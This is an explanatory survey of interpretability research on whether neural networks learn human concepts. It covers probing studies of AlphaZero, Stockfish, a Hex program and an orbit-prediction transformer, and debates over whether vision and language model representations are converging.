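In chess networks that play better than hand-built programs, linear probes can find many of the concepts that programmers wrote into those programs. The evidence that the networks use these concepts is much weaker. In physics, a network that predicted orbits accurately failed a test for Newton's concept of force. Most of the evidence comes from board games, where researchers often have both a hand-written and a learned model, and can use the hand-written one to label as many positions as they need.

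### Stockfish's concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing itself. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier examples of human concepts in networks came from systems trained on human-made images or text, and that image classifiers also had human categories built into their task. Human concepts in AlphaZero must have come from somewhere else.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs the expected result of the game and a probability for each move, and the search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Together, they reliably beat the older generation of chess programs. These wins don't prove that the network alone predicts results better than Stockfish's hand-built evaluation function, so the network is a better model only in a loose sense. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the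 search.

In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 themselves. The Stockfish concepts are versions of thirteen basic ones, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score, for different sides and phases of the game. The other 116 include forks, pins, open files and details of the pawn structure. The researchers saved copies of the network throughout its million training steps and trained a sparse linear probe for every concept on each of the 20 layers of each copy. The results for each concept form a grid of layers by training steps, which includes two baselines, the raw input at layer zero and the untrained network at step zero. As a further control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

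For concepts that take a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, could be predicted from the tenth layer onward with an r² above 0.75 in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. This is weak evidence that the networks share the concepts behind the score, because two good evaluations of the same position will usually agree.

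The results for specific tactical facts are more informative. Probes detected with high accuracy whether one side could capture the other's queen. They also detected mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn. Accuracy for mate threats rose throughout the network. A mate threat depends on moves not yet made, so the network must calculate at least one move ahead, a task meant for the search.

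Stockfish's overall score for threats was harder to recover from the network than these individual threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may spread the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use, or it may give the threats different values from those Stockfish's programmers chose. A hand-built concept often combines a distinction with a judgement about how much it matters, so a probe for the combined score can fail even if the network makes the same distinction.

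The threats score was also easier to read from early layers than from late ones. The same was true of Stockfish's scores for material and for imbalance, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops. Either the later layers no longer contain this information or they encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it.

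### Concepts the probes could not find

Most of the concepts that the probes recovered poorly involve pawns. One is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Chess players care about this number because such pawns block the bishop. The probe's accuracy for this concept was low even in the best layer, and for a few other concepts it was close to zero in every layer.

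This may be a weakness of the probes. Pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over many activations, which puts a sparse probe at a disadvantage. The results for material support this explanation. An ordinary linear probe could calculate the difference in material between the two sides from the raw input, but the sparse probe succeeded only on trained networks, with higher accuracy in deeper layers.

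The material result also affects how to interpret the successes. A sparse probe may do better on a trained layer than on the raw input because the network has computed something that no weighted sum of the input could provide, or only because it has gathered information that was already easy to compute into fewer activations. The first explanation is far more likely for mate threats, because they depend on how pieces can move.

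For most of the concepts, accuracy stopped rising by about the tenth layer. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that their concepts describe only the earlier layers and that understanding the later ones will require new methods. They also used an unsupervised method to express each layer's activations as sums of 36 patterns, for a total of 720 across the network. Some were easy to interpret, such as one in the third layer that gives the number of the opponent's pieces that can move to each square. But most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

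When McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, the grids looked very similar. AlphaZero's opening moves varied much more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves that experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs produced networks that gave one of these moves a probability of about 90%, and the other two produced networks that gave the other move a similar probability. This is a small sample, but it suggests that networks can learn similar concepts even when some of their predictions are very different.

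### The probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of 30,000 test positions (about 15) where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

This seems to happen because the two programs search differently. Stockfish's search extends its calculation during a series of captures, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does have to account for the capture. The probe was fitted to predict Stockfish's scores from AlphaZero's activations, which contained information about the capture. Its largest errors were in positions where Stockfish's score was a poor guide to who was winning.

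A probe can therefore fail because the legible model is flawed or because the network lacks the concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that this example is probably exceptional and that most errors may mean the probe is inaccurate. However, they found it in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, not by searching for a striking example.

### Do AlphaZero's evaluations depend on these concepts?

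To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's output, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's expected result v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. They used the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b),

where c is a list of concept values for the position, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. This regression uses no activations. It treats the network as a black box and asks which concepts best account for what comes out.

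They first used the difference in the number of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps, roughly when probes began to detect them in the activations.

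A probe could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and its weight in the regression was close to zero. The network's evaluation therefore doesn't seem to depend directly on imbalance.

A positive weight for king safety is weaker evidence than it looks. The threat-spotting network imagined in the first section would also have a positive weight, because the threats it responds to are more common when the king is exposed.

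Before seeing any of the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, with 100 games from each pairing. He judged that the copy trained for 32,000 steps differed from the 16,000-step copy mainly in how well it understood material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought the main improvement was in king safety, and at 128,000 steps he found the program much better at telling which attacks would succeed. His order matches the regression results, with material first and king safety later. But he was describing how AlphaZero played, and many different internal mechanisms could produce that play.

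These results, like those of the probes, show only correlation. One could test for causation by changing one concept in the position and observing the effect on the output, but changing one chess concept can also change others. For example, if a queen is under attack and is also shielding its own king from another piece, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check. The move would change both "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check". Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may produce activations that no real position would.

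### Hex: testing whether a program can use a pattern

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* used probes and tests of play to look for nine patterns, all taught in beginners' guides, in an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells until one completes a chain between their two edges of the board. The simplest of the nine patterns is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

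For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and others with its pieces scattered at random, and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged all the cells with a fixed scramble, which keeps the information on the board but destroys any pattern that matters in Hex. The probes beat this control for most patterns. Patterns that could win the game immediately were easiest to detect in the last layers, while those useful only in the longer term were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

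The researchers then built 100 test boards for each pattern. On a board for the bridge, the opponent moves into one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it replies in the other. By the end of training, the program could use every pattern of this helpful type to win.

AlphaZero did worse with dead cells, empty cells that can't affect the result no matter who fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the trained program did so in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead cells were also less successful. The researchers suggest that training doesn't discourage AlphaZero from wasting a move if the move doesn't change who wins. This fits the maximum-entropy argument. A concept that people find useful may do little to improve a model's predictions of the result, and training then provides little pressure to learn it.

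The tests of play are better evidence than a probe that the program uses a pattern, but they don't show that it wins because of the internal feature the probe found. The researchers did not check whether the program played badly on the same boards where the probe failed to recognise the pattern. They also acknowledge that a program could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by blocking an opponent who is about to complete a chain. Success rates differed between patterns, though, so this general skill is probably not the whole explanation.

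During training, the program began to pass the tests of play before the probes improved. Its search found the winning replies first, and the network, which trains by imitating the search, encoded the patterns later. So for part of training, the program as a whole could use a bridge that a linear probe could not yet detect in its network.

### Stockfish's hand-built function and its neural network

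Stockfish provides a cleaner comparison than AlphaZero because its programmers added a neural network to a program that already had a hand-built evaluation function. For several versions, Stockfish could run with either one. The network immediately raised its playing strength by 80 Elo points, even though it slightly slowed the search. With that advantage, it should score about 61% against the hand-built version. The two versions otherwise worked in the same way, so the improvement came from the evaluation.

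Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied both evaluations from version 14.1 to 100,000 positions and measured how much each hand-built concept contributes to them. The hand-built function is the sum of its concepts, so a weighted sum of the concepts explains all its variation. For the network, they looked for the weighted sum that came closest to its output. They then used Shapley values to divide the explained variation among the concepts. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding it to a regression, over all possible selections of the other concepts.

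| Concept | Share of r², hand-built function | Share of r², neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Five terms for individual types of piece | 0.018 | 0.007 |
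| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 |

Shapley values of this kind should add up to the r² of the full regression, and for the network they add up to 0.749. But Pálsson and Björnsson write that the concepts explain less than half of the variation in the network's output. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different data or a different fit. By either figure, the concepts used in the hand-built function leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

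Among the more important concepts, king safety has the largest proportional fall, from 0.086 to 0.019. Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has found a different and more effective way to evaluate king safety, rather than ignoring the king. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, they found that the network was generally better at judging threats, including forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The hand-built function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king.

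This has at least two possible explanations. The network may have a better version of the same concept, one that separates dangerous attacks from harmless ones. Or it may work like the threat-spotter and respond to particular attacks without any general representation of an exposed king. A regression on the old king-safety score can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need labels that match what strong players mean by an exposed king, which the score written by Stockfish's programmers may not capture.

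Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. Accuracy for "winnable" was more than four times as high, while accuracy for "space" hardly changed. Those two concepts are near opposite ends of the table, which suggests that the network makes its most important concepts easy to read. However, accuracy was generally low for king safety and threats. King safety could still be easier to read in the deeper layers, which the researchers did not probe. Those layers compress the network's information heavily and send positions through different sub-networks according to the number of pieces left.

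Prompted by doubts about the reliability of probing, Pálsson and Björnsson later compared several probe designs on a world-class chess program. *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson's 2024 thesis on explaining the decisions of such programs, reports that probing results correlate only moderately with the importance of concepts. Ranking concepts by probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what drives the program's evaluation.

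### Chess concepts that people did not have

These studies all begin with concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. This paper is the journal version of the 2023 work that described AlphaZero pushing the pawns in front of its own king.

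The method relies on comparisons that AlphaZero makes during its search. From a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the preference, activations along the preferred line should contain more of that concept than activations along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore look for a direction v that satisfies

v·a⁺ₜ ≥ v·a⁻ₜ at every move t,

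where a⁺ₜ and a⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the rejected line. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total absolute weight, so that it involves few activations. To find a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as the loss of a piece, one reverses the inequality. Comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones, which branch off at different moves, makes a meaningless solution less likely.

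Many directions could still satisfy the inequalities by accident, so Schut and colleagues apply two filters. One keeps a concept only if it is teachable, meaning that another AI agent trained on example positions for the concept gets better at other positions of the same type. Training on examples for a random direction should produce no such improvement.

The other filter tests whether a concept is new, using the rank of a set of activations, which is the number of independent directions they contain. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In layer 19 and in one of the layers that choose the move, the activations from AlphaZero's games had the higher rank. The raw inputs from its games had the lower rank, so more varied positions don't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in those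 two layers and kept those that activations from human games accounted for less well than activations from AlphaZero's games did. They acknowledge that rank is only a rough measure of the number of concepts, and grandmasters might still be able to describe a direction that is missing from their games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so it can move its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

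Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, were then taught the concepts by studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. Afterward, they seemed to get better at finding its moves, and their comments indicated that they understood the plans behind them. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with AlphaZero's style in general.

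Schut and colleagues treat the set of human concepts as something that can grow. If people can learn a network's concepts from examples, they may still come to understand an internal feature that matches no existing word. But the grandmasters in the study are among the best players in the world, and a computer could supply the best moves for the positions they learned from. The researchers note that other fields may need a new language to communicate such concepts.

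### An orbit model without Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted them with great precision. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravitation, which also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

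The researchers simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, with a wide range of masses, positions and speeds. The simulation left out the planets' effects on each other because the planets were so light compared with the sun. The researchers recorded the coordinates of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, in sequences of 1,000 observations. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict how the sequences continued. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

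They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small dataset to output the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. Its predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough for it to generalize correctly if it had learned to describe orbits in Newton's terms. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted the predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

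*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to this study, notes that the failure occurred in a network about the size of GPT-2 even with a dataset of 20 billion tokens, and investigates the cause. It describes the result as a failure of forces to emerge in the network's internal representations. That claim goes further than the fine-tuning test can support, because the test examines outputs, not activations.

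### What the orbit result does and does not rule out

The orbit model's predictions probably do imply Newton's law, in the sense used here. Suppose a model predicts the positions of Earth and Mars every ten days, and treat both orbits as circles. For three successive positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ of a planet, calculate

x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃.

This measures how much the path bends. Over short intervals, it is approximately the planet's acceleration multiplied by the square of the interval. With the Earth–Sun distance set to 1, it is 0.0295 for Earth and 0.0127 for Mars, pointing towards the Sun in both cases. Earth's value is 2.32 times Mars's, which matches Newton's inverse-square law, because Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and 1.524² is 2.32.

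Anyone can calculate the acceleration due to gravity from a list of predicted positions. The predictions have to be very accurate, because an error of 0.01 in one position could change the calculated acceleration for Earth by a third. If they are, a search for Newton's law in the network's outputs will succeed even when the network generalizes as if the law didn't exist.

The force on a planet is harder to recover than its acceleration. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network can therefore predict orbits almost perfectly with very little information about the planet's mass. The failure on forces may be partly due to this, and not only to the network's tendency to learn rules of thumb.

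Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict an orbit around a single sun. Newton's ontology is better because it also covers moons, tides and falling objects, none of which were in the training data, but this wider coverage adds little to a log score on orbits. A network trained on a wider range of physical systems might do better on the same test, since rules of thumb for ellipses would no longer be enough.

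### Testing a model by what it learns next

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe, although it is quite different from a probe that reads activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize in one way when the data would permit many. The method first specifies a set of states that should matter, such as all possible positions on a game board. It then gives each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a small sample of the labels, and checks its predictions for other inputs. After many repetitions with new random labels, one can calculate two numbers:

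- how often the network makes the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state
- how often it makes different predictions for two inputs that lead to different states.

A network that organized its inputs by state would always give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. For sequences that lead to different boards, its answers should differ about half the time, since the labels are random. Both measurements are needed because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

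For continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, the method compares the network with an ideal learner that is given the true state. It measures how well one input's prediction can be guessed from another's, and checks whether the same pairs of inputs are related in this way for both the network and the ideal learner. The orbit model did badly on this version too.

The method also produced weak results for networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by surrounding them. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to find the state of the board in such networks. Vafa and colleagues note that those results depended on whether the probe's labels described discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Their own test gives the same answer for both descriptions, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

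The Othello networks seemed to track the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can permit the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike when they learned a new task. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move in a list of legal ones. The board may be decodable from the network's activations, but its predictions on a new task depend more on which moves are legal than on the full board.

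Vafa and colleagues argue that their method can identify which of several decodable descriptions a network relies on, and that a standard probe can't. They also found that networks that scored higher on their method did better when fine-tuned for tasks that depend on the state. But fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the outcome depends on the training procedure as well as on what the network had already learned. A network could contain a convenient representation of the board that brief fine-tuning fails to use. Probing the same network's activations and swapping the concept between inputs would help show whether this had happened.

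### How the cases compare

The table shows how far each study got on the scale from decodable to used.

| System | Is the concept decodable? | Is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (McGrath and colleagues) | Yes for many concepts, but poorly for several pawn concepts | Untested; the output correlates with material, mobility, threats and king safety |
| AlphaZero-type program, Hex (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*) | Yes for most patterns, less well for dead cells | The program can win with the helpful patterns, but the cause is untested |
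| Stockfish 14.1's network (Pálsson and Björnsson) | Partly; king safety and threats score low in the first hidden layer | Untested; the output depends little on the old king-safety score |
| AlphaZero, unfamiliar concepts (Schut and colleagues) | Yes, because the method searches for linear directions | The directions match the search's preferences, and people and another agent learned from the examples |
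| Orbit model (Vafa and colleagues) | Fine-tuning doesn't answer this directly | No sign that the network uses Newtonian force to learn new tasks |

The difference between chess and orbits may have more to do with the training task than with the type of network. AlphaZero has to evaluate a vast range of positions, and it loses games if it misjudges a mate threat. Mate threats are among the concepts that probes recover best. The Hex program loses nothing by filling a dead cell in a position that is already decided, and the orbit model can predict ellipses without working out the planets' masses. In these cases, the concepts that were hard to find are ones that the training task did little to reward learning. With so few cases, this is only a hypothesis. Pawn structure looks like an exception, because it was hard to find even though it affects the result of many chess games, but the use of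 sparse probes may explain this.

None of these experiments tests the lowest grade, whether a network's predictions imply a concept. Testing this for king safety would require the results of AlphaZero's own games, because its network predicts the outcome of games between copies of itself. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on positions from human games. The results of those games would be unsuitable, because humans defend less accurately and so may lose far more often with an exposed king.

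## Do human concepts become easier or harder to recover as models improve?

No single trend has emerged. Among image classifiers, more accurate networks match human judgements of similarity hardly any better than less accurate ones, and the training data and objective affect the match much more. As language models have improved, they have come to match vision models more closely in which things they represent as similar. But that match is coarse, some of its reported growth came from the way researchers measured it, and it seems to be levelling off among recent language models.

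### Three expectations

Researchers disagree about how the recoverability of a human concept changes with a model's log score.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data with different objectives. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the world behind them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions.

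Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is similar but explicitly includes people. It holds that a wide variety of minds, human and artificial, will settle on roughly the same concepts (natural latents are his attempt to make this precise), so it predicts a curve that rises and flattens near the top. The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts the same curve only if people share the representation that networks converge on, because networks could also converge on concepts that no person has. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. If brains do share the representation, whatever pushes networks towards it should also make their activations more like brain activity.

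Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected models to become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improve. This account comes from Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger cautioned was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are messy, in Olah's view because they can't fully express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. He expected concepts to become crisper and easier to recognise as networks improve further, up to about human-level performance. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Beyond human level, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger thought this final decline in interpretability might reflect the limits of an unaided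 human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might avoid it.

Recoverability may have no general relationship to accuracy and may instead depend mostly on the training data, the task and the concept. If so, a plot of the two across many networks would show no clear trend, and changing the training data could make a concept easier to recover without making the network more accurate. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar claim about agreement between networks, which it attributes to the quality and quantity of their data.

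### Rising accuracy is not the same as overtaking people

There are two ways to test these expectations. A researcher can compare many learned models to see whether a concept becomes easier to recover as accuracy rises, or she can check whether the concept is still recoverable when a learned model becomes more accurate than the legible model the concept came from. Nearly all the evidence below comes from the first kind of test. It can't rule out Olah's curve, because a concept that becomes easier to recover as weak models improve might still become harder to recover once models pass human level.

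There is no good hand-written model of everyday photographs for vision networks to overtake, so the reference point has to be human performance. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) notes that by some measures the best networks already outperform the best individual people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. However, people chose ImageNet's categories, and a network that abandoned them would get a low score, so ImageNet is a poor place to look for alien concepts. AlphaZero is a better place because it learned without human labels, and the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters are at least consistent with Olah's prediction.

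### What better predictions guarantee

For the implied grade, the maximum-entropy argument partly answers this question. Adding a concept can't improve the model's log score by more than the model's shortfall from the best possible score. So, by Pinsker's inequality, the largest possible error in the average of a yes-or-no concept shrinks as models improve.

The actual error can still grow as the model improves, as it did in the second imaginary town. The limit also applies to every yes-or-no feature of the data, including ones no person would think of, so it isn't specific to human concepts. And it's hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows the best possible log score for English text.

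For the decodable grade, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem similar to the one in *Concept Component Analysis*. If a language model predicts the next token perfectly, its last layer is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the concepts behind the text. The theorem doesn't require the text to reveal those concepts completely, which is realistic because a sentence may not show its writer's intent or tone.

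Liu and colleagues report that experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of language models fit the theorem. But the theorem covers only perfect predictions, so it doesn't imply that concepts become steadily easier to decode as predictions improve. Nielsen and colleagues' shuffled networks made nearly identical predictions, but their last layers were not nearly identical, which is a reason to doubt such steady improvement.

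### Image classifiers and human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested vision networks on human judgements about photographs of everyday objects. Each time, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. More than 5,000 people made 1.46 million of these choices. To get a network's choice, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar activations and took the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model of their choices could match only about 67% of them.

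The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its match with human choices was only 0.099. The type of test doesn't explain the weak correlation, because ImageNet accuracy was a good predictor of performance on similar triplets built from the categories of another image collection instead of from human judgements. The number of parameters made no difference. The match with human choices varied substantially between training objectives, even within the same architecture, but varied little between architectures trained with the same objective, despite large differences in accuracy. Networks matched human choices better if they had learned from pictures paired with text, or from larger and more varied collections than ImageNet.

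This test is stricter than a test of decodability because it uses the network's own distances between pictures, and a network could encode every human concept but give some of them too little weight in those distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear transformation to the activations and tested it on new pictures. The transformation improved the match substantially, but the correlation between the improved match and ImageNet accuracy was still only 0.222.

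After this transformation, the best networks matched 60 to 61.5% of human choices, compared with about 64% for a model fitted directly to the human judgements. The image–text networks had similar results even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data of the same type probably wouldn't close the gap.

The model fitted to human judgements has 45 dimensions, many of which people can name, such as "food" or "animal". Food and animal concepts were easy to recover from the networks, while sports and royalty concepts were harder. For most networks, a linear probe predicted the dimensions that mattered most to people with an r² above 0.7, but the fit was worse for less important dimensions. The ranking of the networks also depended on the concept. Before the linear transformation, image–text networks were among the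 worst at vehicles, where some ImageNet classifiers did best. After it, the image–text networks were among the best for almost every concept, with a particularly large lead for sports.

These results suggest that there is no general trend. AlexNet ranked at the bottom for almost every concept, as Olah's account would predict, but so did the EfficientNets, a later and much more accurate family of networks. The study covers only concrete objects and uses only linear probes.

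*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to convergence. It found that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgements. A network can make many of the same distinctions as people even if more accurate networks don't make more of them, so this finding is compatible with the earlier results.

The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found networks and brains to be substantially similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that networks trained on more data make errors that are somewhat more human-like but don't necessarily fit brain data better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports a decline in how well high-performing networks model the inferotemporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects.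 *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the general point in its title. A decline fits Olah's curve better than it fits convergence, but it is only indirect evidence about concepts, since a network could encode "dog" clearly in a pattern unlike the activity of a monkey's neurons.

### Measuring agreement between networks

Most research on convergence compares networks with each other instead of testing for named concepts. The usual method, mutual nearest neighbours, works even if the two networks have different numbers of activations. For each picture in a collection, the researcher finds the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in one network, then does the same in the other network. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researcher gives the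 vision model the pictures and the language model their captions.

If two networks place the same pictures close together, a concept that corresponds to one neighbourhood in the first will probably correspond to one in the second. The score is therefore relevant to concept recovery, although it uses no human labels.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement among 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Agreement between the two kinds of model rose roughly linearly with the language model's log score, which is higher when the model needs fewer bits per byte of text.

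The highest score was about 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement plus noise or major differences that still need explaining.

### Width and depth can inflate the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures increase with a network's size even if the networks have nothing in common. One of these is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It takes each network's table of similarities between all pairs of inputs and measures how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1. Suppose two networks each produce d completely random activations for n inputs. Their linear CKA will be about

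d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, this gives a similarity of 0.5 for 1,024 activations and 0.89 for 8,192. Activations in real networks are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but wider networks still look more alike than they are.

Deeper networks also have more chances to get a high score by luck. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

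Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole search over layers. They do this many times and find a threshold c that the shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the original score is below c. For example, a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09.

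Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, a much weaker but still positive trend. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level for that measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link Huh and colleagues found between performance and similarity is limited to nearest neighbours.

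*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had higher CKA than trained ones. A high CKA between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same concepts.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. For each network, the paper links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then measures how many links two networks' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap also generally grows with the models' capacity. The paper treats the tree as a global structure, but such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. Some of the growth may therefore be the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already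 found.

You and colleagues also found that the trend flattened when they weighted each shared link by how closely its two lengths agreed. In their middle setting, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to less than 0.0001. Because this standard is very strict, the flat trend rules out precise agreement about distances but not rough agreement.

### How fine is the agreement?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that 1,024 pictures were too few. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both networks will pick it. With millions of pictures, their choices could reasonably differ. A vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption that mentions the same make.

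They compared DINOv2, a vision model that learns from pictures alone, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The models' agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole fall. When they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew.

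A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Suppose the two models matched only in which 7% of the collection they placed closest to a given picture, and their neighbours were otherwise random picks from that group. The score would then be about 0.135 in the small collection, as observed, but only about 0.00001 in the large one. The models therefore seem to match at a finer level than that. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches they examined in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as two slightly different crops of the same photograph.

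Short captions are another possible explanation, because a language model can't represent details that the caption leaves out. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increased agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with detailed captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. It reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that compares the order of all the distances between pictures, and 83 to 92% on CKA, which a few broad patterns dominate.

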